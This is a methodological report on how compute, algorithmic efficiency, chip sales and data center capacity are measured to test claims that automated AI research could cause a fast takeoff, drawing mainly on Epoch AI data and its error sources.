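# Measuring AI and compute progress to test claims of a fast takeoff

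## What a fast takeoff claims and which measurements bear on it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months or a few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used an earlier, stricter definition in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes to days and called those lasting months or years "moderate", as the research group AI Impacts recounts in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

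The main argument for a fast takeoff today is about AI automating AI research. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. If they come to do the rest of the research too, each generation could speed up work on the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term intelligence explosion for a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Such an explosion would be a likely cause of a fast takeoff, though it could also stall before AI got far past human ability.

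Both claims are about speed, which people can measure. It is harder to choose what to measure and to know beforehand which result would change anyone's mind.

### The feedback loops

The mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it further. The loop can run through software, chip design or chip production, and these routes differ mainly in how long one cycle takes. Ord (2026) calls this length of time the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

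Software means everything except the chips: model architectures, training methods, data, code, and the tools around a model. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately. When AI designs better chips for existing manufacturing processes, a factory still has to make them and someone has to install them. Improving chip production is slower still, since better factories and machines take years to build. Money also feeds the loops. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe a cycle in which better AI automates more tasks, earns more, and so attracts more investment in better AI.

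Most of the current debate concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, because software is the quickest route. Such an explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the fixed stock as a simplifying assumption. The stock will keep growing, so an explosion of some kind is more likely than the software-only analysis implies. The software-only case still matters for regulation, because if software alone can cause an explosion, a regulator who only counts chips would get no warning.

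Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research skill, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes AI that matches experts and costs no more to run than today's systems.

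Chan and colleagues list reasons why twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster. Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Some steps simply take time, such as large training runs, which can last three months or more. The dispute is over how much these constraints would slow progress.

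### Compute, software and the units

Compute is computing power, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. AI companies use it to train models, to run them (inference), and to do research experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Inference cost OpenAI another $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI.

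In a software-driven explosion, all these uses compete for the same chips, because a chip running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiment at the same time.

Hardware progress brings more compute, through better chips or more money spent on them. Software progress gets more out of each chip. Forethought divides software progress into efficiency improvements, where a new system does the same thing with less compute, and capability improvements, where it does something new or does the same thing better. Efficiency is easier to measure, because researchers can fix a level of performance and compare how much compute it took to reach that level in different years. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that the compute needed for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. There is no comparable measure for the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which was largely the same model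 tuned for conversation and given a usable interface. The two kinds of improvement also overlap, because a developer who needs less compute for training can use the compute saved to train something more capable.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, in training or in inference. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles both its physical compute and its algorithmic efficiency has four times as much effective compute.

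Researchers report growth sometimes as a yearly factor and sometimes as a doubling time. Log points per year put both on one scale: they equal the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 0.69 divided by the doubling time in years. For example, growth of 2.5-fold a year is 0.92 log points per year, or a doubling about every nine months. In log points, the growth of effective compute is the growth of compute plus the growth of efficiency, so it is easy to see how much each contributes.

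### Why the threshold is 1

The returns to research effort, which researchers write as r, largely determine whether the software loop speeds up or dies away. The value of r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever put into the field, so each doubling takes as much work as everything before it.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes half the time. If r is one half, the workforce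 has grown by only about 40%, so the next doubling takes longer and progress slows down.

Economists derive r from a standard growth model in which ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues count only labor as research effort, which gives a lower r than counting compute as well. They also point out that r must drop below 1 eventually, since computation has physical limits, and that nobody knows how far off those limits are. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent in the growth equation. The threshold is 1 there too, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

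### Three predictions for the data

AI progress could continue at a steady exponential rate, speed up once and settle at a new rate, or keep accelerating on its own even with fixed compute. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

Steady progress is a straight line on that chart, and a flat line if the rate is plotted in log points per year. AI may be doing a growing share of the research in this case, but new ideas become harder to find about as fast as AI's help increases.

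On a log scale, a one-time speed-up appears as a straight line that becomes steeper at one point and then continues straight. One would expect this if, for example, AI took over coding but people still had to do everything else. Research would get faster by some factor, and the remaining tasks would then limit any further speed-up.

Self-sustaining acceleration would appear as a curve that keeps bending upward, with each doubling shorter than the last, while the line for compute stays flat. In an example from Chan and colleagues, where r is about 1.4 and there is no shortage of compute or data, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

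The example also shows that the early stretch would be hard to interpret. The first three doublings take less than a year, and in noisy data they could look much like a one-time jump in the rate. Only the later doublings would distinguish the two. A worse problem is that nobody has observed AI progress with compute fixed. Every existing series comes from years when compute was growing fast, and some software advances, such as the transformer architecture, help much more at large scale, so a measured gain in "software" may be due in good part to added compute. Testing the self-sustaining prediction requires subtracting the contribution of compute, and the result depends on the method used.

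A fast takeoff does not require progress to become infinite at a definite date, either. Some models of the explosion predict this, and a skeptic might take the absurd result as a refutation, but Ord shows that the infinity mostly comes from treating the feedback loop as continuous. If each cycle takes some minimum time, growth can outrun every exponential and still be finite at every date. Progress would then come in steps, one per generation, which is another reason for caution about a bend in a curve drawn through two or three points.

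### How measurements entered the argument

The idea of a fast takeoff is older than any of the data used to test it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument shows that each improvement could lead to another, but he put no numbers on it and left open whether the gains would grow or shrink with each round.

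Yudkowsky (2013) made that the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. As Enrico Fermi's team drew out a control rod in stages, the neutron count rose and leveled off each time. After the last pull it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reactor down, because each neutron now led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, just above 1. Fermi could predict this because he understood uranium. Nobody understands the improvement of minds that well, so Yudkowsky asked only that each side write its view as a growth curve relating cumulative investment to output, and then say which historical observations would rule that curve out.

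The evidence available in 2013 was indirect. It came from the evolution of human brains, the progress of computer chips and the strength of chess programs. Yudkowsky already expected an intelligence explosion, and admitted he would probably look for a fault in any model that didn't predict one. He also wrote in the report that good data on the top warning sign of an imminent explosion would probably never exist.

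In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that requires no theory of minds. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so even this "slow" takeoff would be a huge upheaval. AI Impacts looked for times in history when output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. They found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse.

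The test is clear and anyone can apply it, but output may be a late signal. The compute-centric slides distinguish a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and the two could be far apart in time. Chan and colleagues note that even AI well beyond human level might be slow to change the economy, because physical experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. A government that waited for the output figures could find that the capability takeoff had already happened.

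Chan and colleagues therefore ask for data from inside the research process. To judge how likely an explosion is, they want to know how much compute, data, tasks that are hard to automate and slow processes hold back progress. They also want better estimates of r, which require knowing how companies split R&D spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. Companies seldom publish that split. To detect the onset of an explosion, they want to track the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, for instance in algorithmic efficiency. Much of this data exists only inside the companies, which use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. They concede that an explosion has not yet been precisely defined, so there is no agreed threshold for deciding that one has begun.

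The table lists the main candidates. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one research input, such as labor, can replace another, such as compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many models' scores on many benchmarks. Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or organization's work.

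| Quantity | Claim it tests | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | Progress can speed up without faster hardware growth | Capabilities accelerate while compute growth holds steady or slows | Capabilities speed up and slow down with compute |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Software progress is accelerating | Several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last | A constant rate, or gains that appear only at larger scale |
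| Returns to research effort (r) | A fully automated loop would accelerate | r above 1 after subtracting the effect of compute | r below 1 |
| Elasticity of substitution between labor and compute | More AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments | A value of 1 or more, or small experiments that predict large-scale results | A value well below 1, with experiments that must grow along with frontier models |
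| Time horizon and Epoch Capabilities Index | Capabilities are accelerating | A trend that keeps bending upward | A straight trend, or a single kink |
| Uplift | AI already speeds up AI research | A factor well above 1 that rises with each new model | A factor near 1, or one that stops rising |
| AI's share of research work | The loop is closing | A share approaching the whole, including the choice of what to try | A share that stalls on a core of human tasks |
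| Generation time | The loop can turn quickly | Shorter gaps between successive improved systems | A floor of months under training and testing |
| World output | Takeoff is fast in Christiano's sense | A one-year doubling with no completed four-year doubling before it | A four-year doubling that finishes first |

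## How databases of AI models are built and checked

Subtracting compute's contribution from AI progress requires knowing how fast compute is growing. The longest public series comes from Epoch AI's database of AI models, which began with 123 systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The database now has 3,731 models, the oldest from 1950, but only 1,429 (38%) have a figure for training compute.

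### What a record contains

Epoch AI illustrates its database fields with Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. The bibliographic fields list the developer, authors, country, release date, citations and a link to the best source. The training fields show that Meta used 1,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 1,728 hours, at about 42% of their peak speed, to train a network with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training took 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1.1 million in 2023 dollars. The remaining fields describe the record itself, including the method behind the compute figure, a confidence label and a free-text note with the calculation. The note is the most useful field for a skeptic, who can redo the arithmetic and see which inputs came from Meta and which are assumptions.

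Most records in Epoch AI's database are incomplete. It has parameter counts for 64% of models, the chip type for 32%, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and the utilization for 2%.

Epoch AI's staff find new models through company releases, academic papers, news and a weekly automated web search. Prominent models usually enter the database within days, but Epoch AI warns that others can take months. The compute estimate often comes later than the rest of the entry. The most recent data, where a new acceleration would appear, are therefore always the least complete.

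Researchers seldom fit a trend to the whole database. They most often use the subset of 1,128 notable models. A model is notable if it was the best at a recognized task, had over a million monthly users, cost a lot to train, was highly cited or was historically important. Staff can also add models at their discretion. Large-scale models are those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations also use. Frontier models are those that were among the largest by training compute when they were released.

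These definitions vary between Epoch AI's pages. The citation threshold is 1,000 or 5,000, and "frontier" means the top five or the top ten models. The cutoff hardly matters for frontier models. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tried every cutoff from five to twenty and found growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year. The cost rule for notable models is a bigger concern. It includes any model that cost at least $1 million or 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. This favors models that used a lot of compute, which could raise the fitted growth rate slightly.

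### Counting operations and counting hardware

Some developers publish their training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI mostly uses two methods.

One is to count arithmetic operations. When a language model processes a token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass through the network to work out how to adjust each parameter, and that takes about twice as much again. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

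training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 2 70B was trained on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, for example "mixture of experts" models, the calculation counts only the active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

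training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for this model, and an A100 can do about 312 trillion operations a second at peak speed. In its note, Epoch AI assumes 40% utilization, which gives a total of 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

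The two results differ by only 9%, and the recorded figure lies between them. This agreement is reassuring because token counts and chip-hours are separate pieces of information, but it depends partly on the choice of 40% utilization. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large training runs, and over that range the hardware estimate for Llama 2 runs from 5.8 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. For Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B, with 15.6 trillion training tokens, counting operations gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the database.

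The two estimates of training compute agree less closely for models that are less well documented. For DNABERT, a 2021 model of DNA sequences, Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* gives 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP based on hardware and 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP based on counting operations. The first figure is 1.7 times the second, and Epoch AI recorded their geometric mean.

If a company discloses neither the tokens nor the chips used to train a model, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

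Estimating training compute from a model's performance makes it harder to test claims of a fast takeoff, because the method can mistake better algorithms for more compute. If a company discovered much better algorithms and trained an excellent model on little compute, this method would assign the model a large compute figure. Epoch AI tries to limit the comparison to models of similar algorithmic efficiency, but in an intelligence explosion, nobody outside the company would know how efficient its algorithms were.

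### Confidence labels and audits

Each record has one confidence label, based on whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is most uncertain, usually compute. "Confident" means the figure is within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Llama 2 70B is "Confident". MedBERT, a medical model, would be "Likely" because its developers reported that one chip ran for a week but not the number format, which alone could change the compute estimate fourfold. GPT-4's compute is "Speculative" because Epoch AI estimated it from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

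Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in early 2024, defined the labels by how many assumptions went into an estimate and gave no numbers. According to the documentation's changelog, the labels changed to 90% intervals on June 19, 2024, so about nine in ten true values should now fall inside the stated range. This definition is better because someone could test it, but only the companies know most of the true values.

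The older guide also describes how staff review entries. A reviewer completes the mandatory fields, checks the calculations and asks whether a model looks far larger or smaller than others from the same year. Reviewers do not have to replicate everything, but the guide recommends thorough spot checks for new contributors and periodic ones for the whole database. If staff know an entry is mistaken, they mark it "Wrong" and leave it out of the notable subset until someone corrects it. These rules are sensible, but comparing each model with its peers means that surprising figures get more scrutiny than figures that fit the trend. Anyone can run their own checks, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) provides the full table as a free download, updated daily.

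Estimates of the training compute for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, differ by a factor of about 300. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much training compute, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI still treated it as an outlier. Including it and a related program lowered the estimated growth of frontier compute after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. But a list that Epoch AI published later gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a 2016 Google translation system. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games, so the gap, which is too wide for any confidence label to cover, may depend on whether those games count as training.

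### What errors do to a trend

Random errors in individual figures have little effect on the growth rate measured over a long series. The same list has 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025, with compute growing 4.7-fold a year. If the models were spread evenly over those years and every compute figure had an independent error of the "Likely" size, up to ten times too high or too low, the errors would largely cancel. The growth rate would change by less than 3%, to between 4.6-fold and 4.8-fold a year.

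Errors in compute estimates distort growth rates more when the period measured is short. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, estimated training compute rose from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 3.9-fold a year. If both figures were off by a factor of three in opposite directions, which is possible even for estimates labelled "Confident", the true rate could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. Epoch AI had the same difficulty in 2024 when it looked only at notable models from the previous 27 months and found growth of 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

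Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. If every estimate were half the true value, the fitted line would be too low but have the right slope. The slope is wrong when the bias changes over time. If the estimates were accurate in 2020 but fell gradually to a third of the true value by 2026, real growth of 6-fold a year would look like 5-fold. Epoch AI says it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

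### How fast training compute is growing

As of November 5, 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. Five-fold annual growth is 1.61 log points per year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and adds up to roughly a 10,000-fold increase since 2020.

Other subsets and periods give different rates, all from Epoch AI's data:

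| Models | Period | Growth per year | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7-fold | 4.3–5.2 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4–12.2 |
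| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020, as of November 2026 | 5-fold | 4–6 |

The 9.5-fold rate stands out because language models started small. They grew quickly until about 2020, when they caught up with the largest models in other fields, and then grew at the same pace as the rest of the frontier. Extending a line fitted to the whole period would have greatly overestimated later growth.

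Medians from single years can mislead even more, because they depend heavily on how many small models happen to be included. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, reports that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and then only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The physical supply of chips did not change that abruptly.

Earlier series had the same problem. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) used 15 systems and found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew 11.5-fold a year. Lyzhov added seven models and concluded that growth had nearly stopped after 2018. Sevilla and colleagues, using a larger dataset, found a doubling about every six months since 2010. They attributed the disagreement to small samples and to combining separate trends for ordinary and very large models.

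In 2024 Epoch AI tested whether compute growth is accelerating by comparing a steady exponential with several alternatives, including hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. It refitted each growth curve to 1,000 random resamplings of the data. For the ten largest models, hyperbolic growth never fit better than a steady exponential, and the data suggested a slowdown around 2018. For notable models, a one-time change in the growth rate fit better in 42% of the resamplings and hyperbolic growth in 24%. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration. Since a change is this hard to detect with fourteen years of data, the method is unlikely to reveal a new one within months.

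Part of the growth in training compute will be hard to sustain because training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI split the increase since 2018 into three components: the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. If a run would take more than about nine months, it makes more sense to start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, give or take two years. It measured growth in run length at 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Without that contribution, 5-fold annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies add chips faster.

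### Compute that the database misses

The biggest weakness of these databases is that leading companies have mostly stopped disclosing their compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked 62 selected models released up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including every one released in 2026. The sample was not random, but the difference is too large to be an accident of how the models were chosen.

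Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary links to a poll from July 2026, a year after Grok 4. At 5-fold growth a year, the largest run by then should have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either the largest runs stopped growing or, more likely, companies stopped publishing enough information for outsiders to estimate their size. The estimate of 5-fold annual growth since 2020 is therefore probably based mostly on models from 2025 and earlier, and is weak evidence about growth in 2026.

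Companies could fix this without publishing their algorithms. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), earlier editions of the index scored developers on disclosing the amount of hardware, its owner, the training time and the amount of computation. Those details, plus the type of chip, would be enough for a decent hardware estimate.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The attempts take compute, but the formula of six operations per parameter and training token leaves them out unless someone adds them separately. Epoch AI has a field for fine-tuning compute, which it has filled in for 7% of models. Comparing two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gives an indirect measure. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1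 on its earlier model V3, mainly by reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's figures are 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, about 18% more.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute may be much larger now than when R1 came out in January 2025. Suppose it had grown to half of all training compute and the database missed all of it. If the shortfall had built up evenly since 2020, true growth would be about 5.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, still within the reported interval. If it had built up in only two years, growth over those years would be about 7-fold a year. The omission therefore has little effect on the long-term trend, but it could hide a recent acceleration in compute growth or make an acceleration in capabilities look as if it came from software.

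The database also overrepresents successes. Companies rarely announce that they have abandoned a large training run, and Epoch AI notes that models far below the frontier are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. The missing failures have little effect on the measured growth of the largest known runs, but a large effect on estimates of the performance that a given amount of compute produces.

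Unreleased models and experiments leave an even larger gap in the databases. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs account for only a small part of R&D compute spending. If an AI company moved its chips from final runs to thousands of small experiments by AI researchers, as it might in a software-driven explosion, the training-compute series could flatten even as research sped up. Data on chips and data centers are better suited to tracking a company's total compute.

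Training compute is therefore a fairly good measure of how fast one input to AI grew between 2010 and 2025, but a poor measure of the capability it produced. For example, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were rival models released within ten days of each other in February 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took ten times as much training compute. Comparing compute with capability across many models would be more informative, but Costa found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. All seven were closed models, and their release dates were clustered. A line through them looks smooth, but it can't be used to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better algorithms, better data or changes in the test.

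## Measuring chips, data centers and spending

Training runs, failed experiments and AI agents all need chips, so a count of chips covers computing that a database of released models misses. But the count doesn't show what people used the chips for.

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers, mostly from revenue, and publishes them in a free database, *AI Chip Sales*. To add up different chips, it converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) with the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because chips keep improving, total computing power can grow faster than the number of chips. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal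 quarter of 2026 than in its second, but Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the calculation is:

chips sold = AI computing revenue × share from one type of chip ÷ average price

Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter. Epoch AI takes the revenue shares mostly from executives' comments on earnings calls, and the prices from press and analyst reports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the chip data checks the estimate for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100. Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion of Hopper revenue at an average of roughly $30,000 a chip, or 4.2 million chips. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The chip counts nearly agree only because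 Epoch AI's revenue and price are both at least a fifth higher than Huang's, and the differences mostly cancel.

Epoch AI's full model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips up to October 2025, while Huang's figures are 4 million and 3 million. The model is therefore about 7% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell, which makes growth look slower than it was. If Huang's round numbers are exact and the changeover took two years, the measured growth in Nvidia's chips of 2.5-fold a year would really be about 2.8-fold.

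The estimates for Google need more assumptions. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, including networking. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of this to Google's chips, then estimates each chip's price from the cost of its parts and a guess at Broadcom's profit margin. It estimates that a TPU v7 costs $12,000, while other analysts' estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

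Epoch AI's largest known error was its January 2026 estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which it extrapolated from two large data centers. A month later Amazon said it had just over 1.4 million. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' figures, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

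Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia, whose chips made up over 60% of the total in its January 2026 data. The figures count chips that suppliers have delivered, which may not be running yet. They don't subtract retired chips, but this matters little while the stock is growing so fast.

### Estimating data center power from outside

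Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and most large AI data centers have cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database explains how to estimate a data center's power from satellite images. Staff identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They then estimate each unit's cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products.

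IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

The images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Permits also list backup generators, which companies often size to power the whole site, and some companies announce their power capacity. Epoch AI's six estimates for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, based on different kinds of evidence, range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

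Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The real errors may be larger, because Epoch tuned its cooling model on some of the same cases it uses to check the model. Misidentified equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

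Converting power to computing capacity also requires knowing which chips a data center uses. Based on Epoch AI's figures for chip power, speed and overhead, 100 MW of IT power could run Google TPU v5p chips equivalent to about 49,000 H100s, or newer TPU v6e chips equivalent to about 140,000. A wrong guess about the chip can therefore distort the result more than an error in the power estimate. When Epoch AI doesn't know the chip, it infers it from estimates of which companies own which chips. The power figures are a useful check on the chip sales data, but the computing figures are less independent of that data.

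Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That range is too wide for measuring the total, but the database is good for tracking the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven months. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites grew about 1.4-fold a year.

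### How fast the stock is growing

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) found that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The H100 caused most of the 2023 surge. In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, quarterly sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 rose from about 32,000 in late 2022 to 422,000 a year later. The total computing power of all other chips in the data only about doubled over the same period.

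Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

A doubling every nine months is not new. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance had doubled every nine months, while power needs and hardware cost had doubled every year. This series tracks the performance of individual systems rather than worldwide sales, but neither series suggests that hardware growth has recently accelerated.

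The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li estimated that all the chips sold up to mid-2026 could do 4.6 times as much agent work as the stock a year earlier. Their peak 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The two growth rates differ because, to produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the agent's record of its work so far from memory. In long tasks it often spends more time waiting for this data than calculating, so more memory and faster connections help even if the arithmetic is no faster. The H200, for example, has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, but Epoch AI puts the two in one category because their computing speeds are similar.

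Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 shows that the average chip's capacity for agent work per unit of peak speed rose about 1.8-fold. That gain came from hardware, but someone who measured hardware only in H100-equivalents would wrongly credit it to software. Agent capacity is a better measure of how many AI researchers a company can run, while peak computing power matters more for training. The 4.6 figure covers only one year, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

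### What the spending buys

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Spending at the top of those ranges would be 1.8 times the 2025 total.

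These sums are a poor measure of research input. They include land, buildings and equipment for ordinary cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that even at an AI data center, $12 billion of the $38 billion cost per gigawatt of IT power goes to construction, land and utilities. Companies also spend much of the money before anyone can use the chips.

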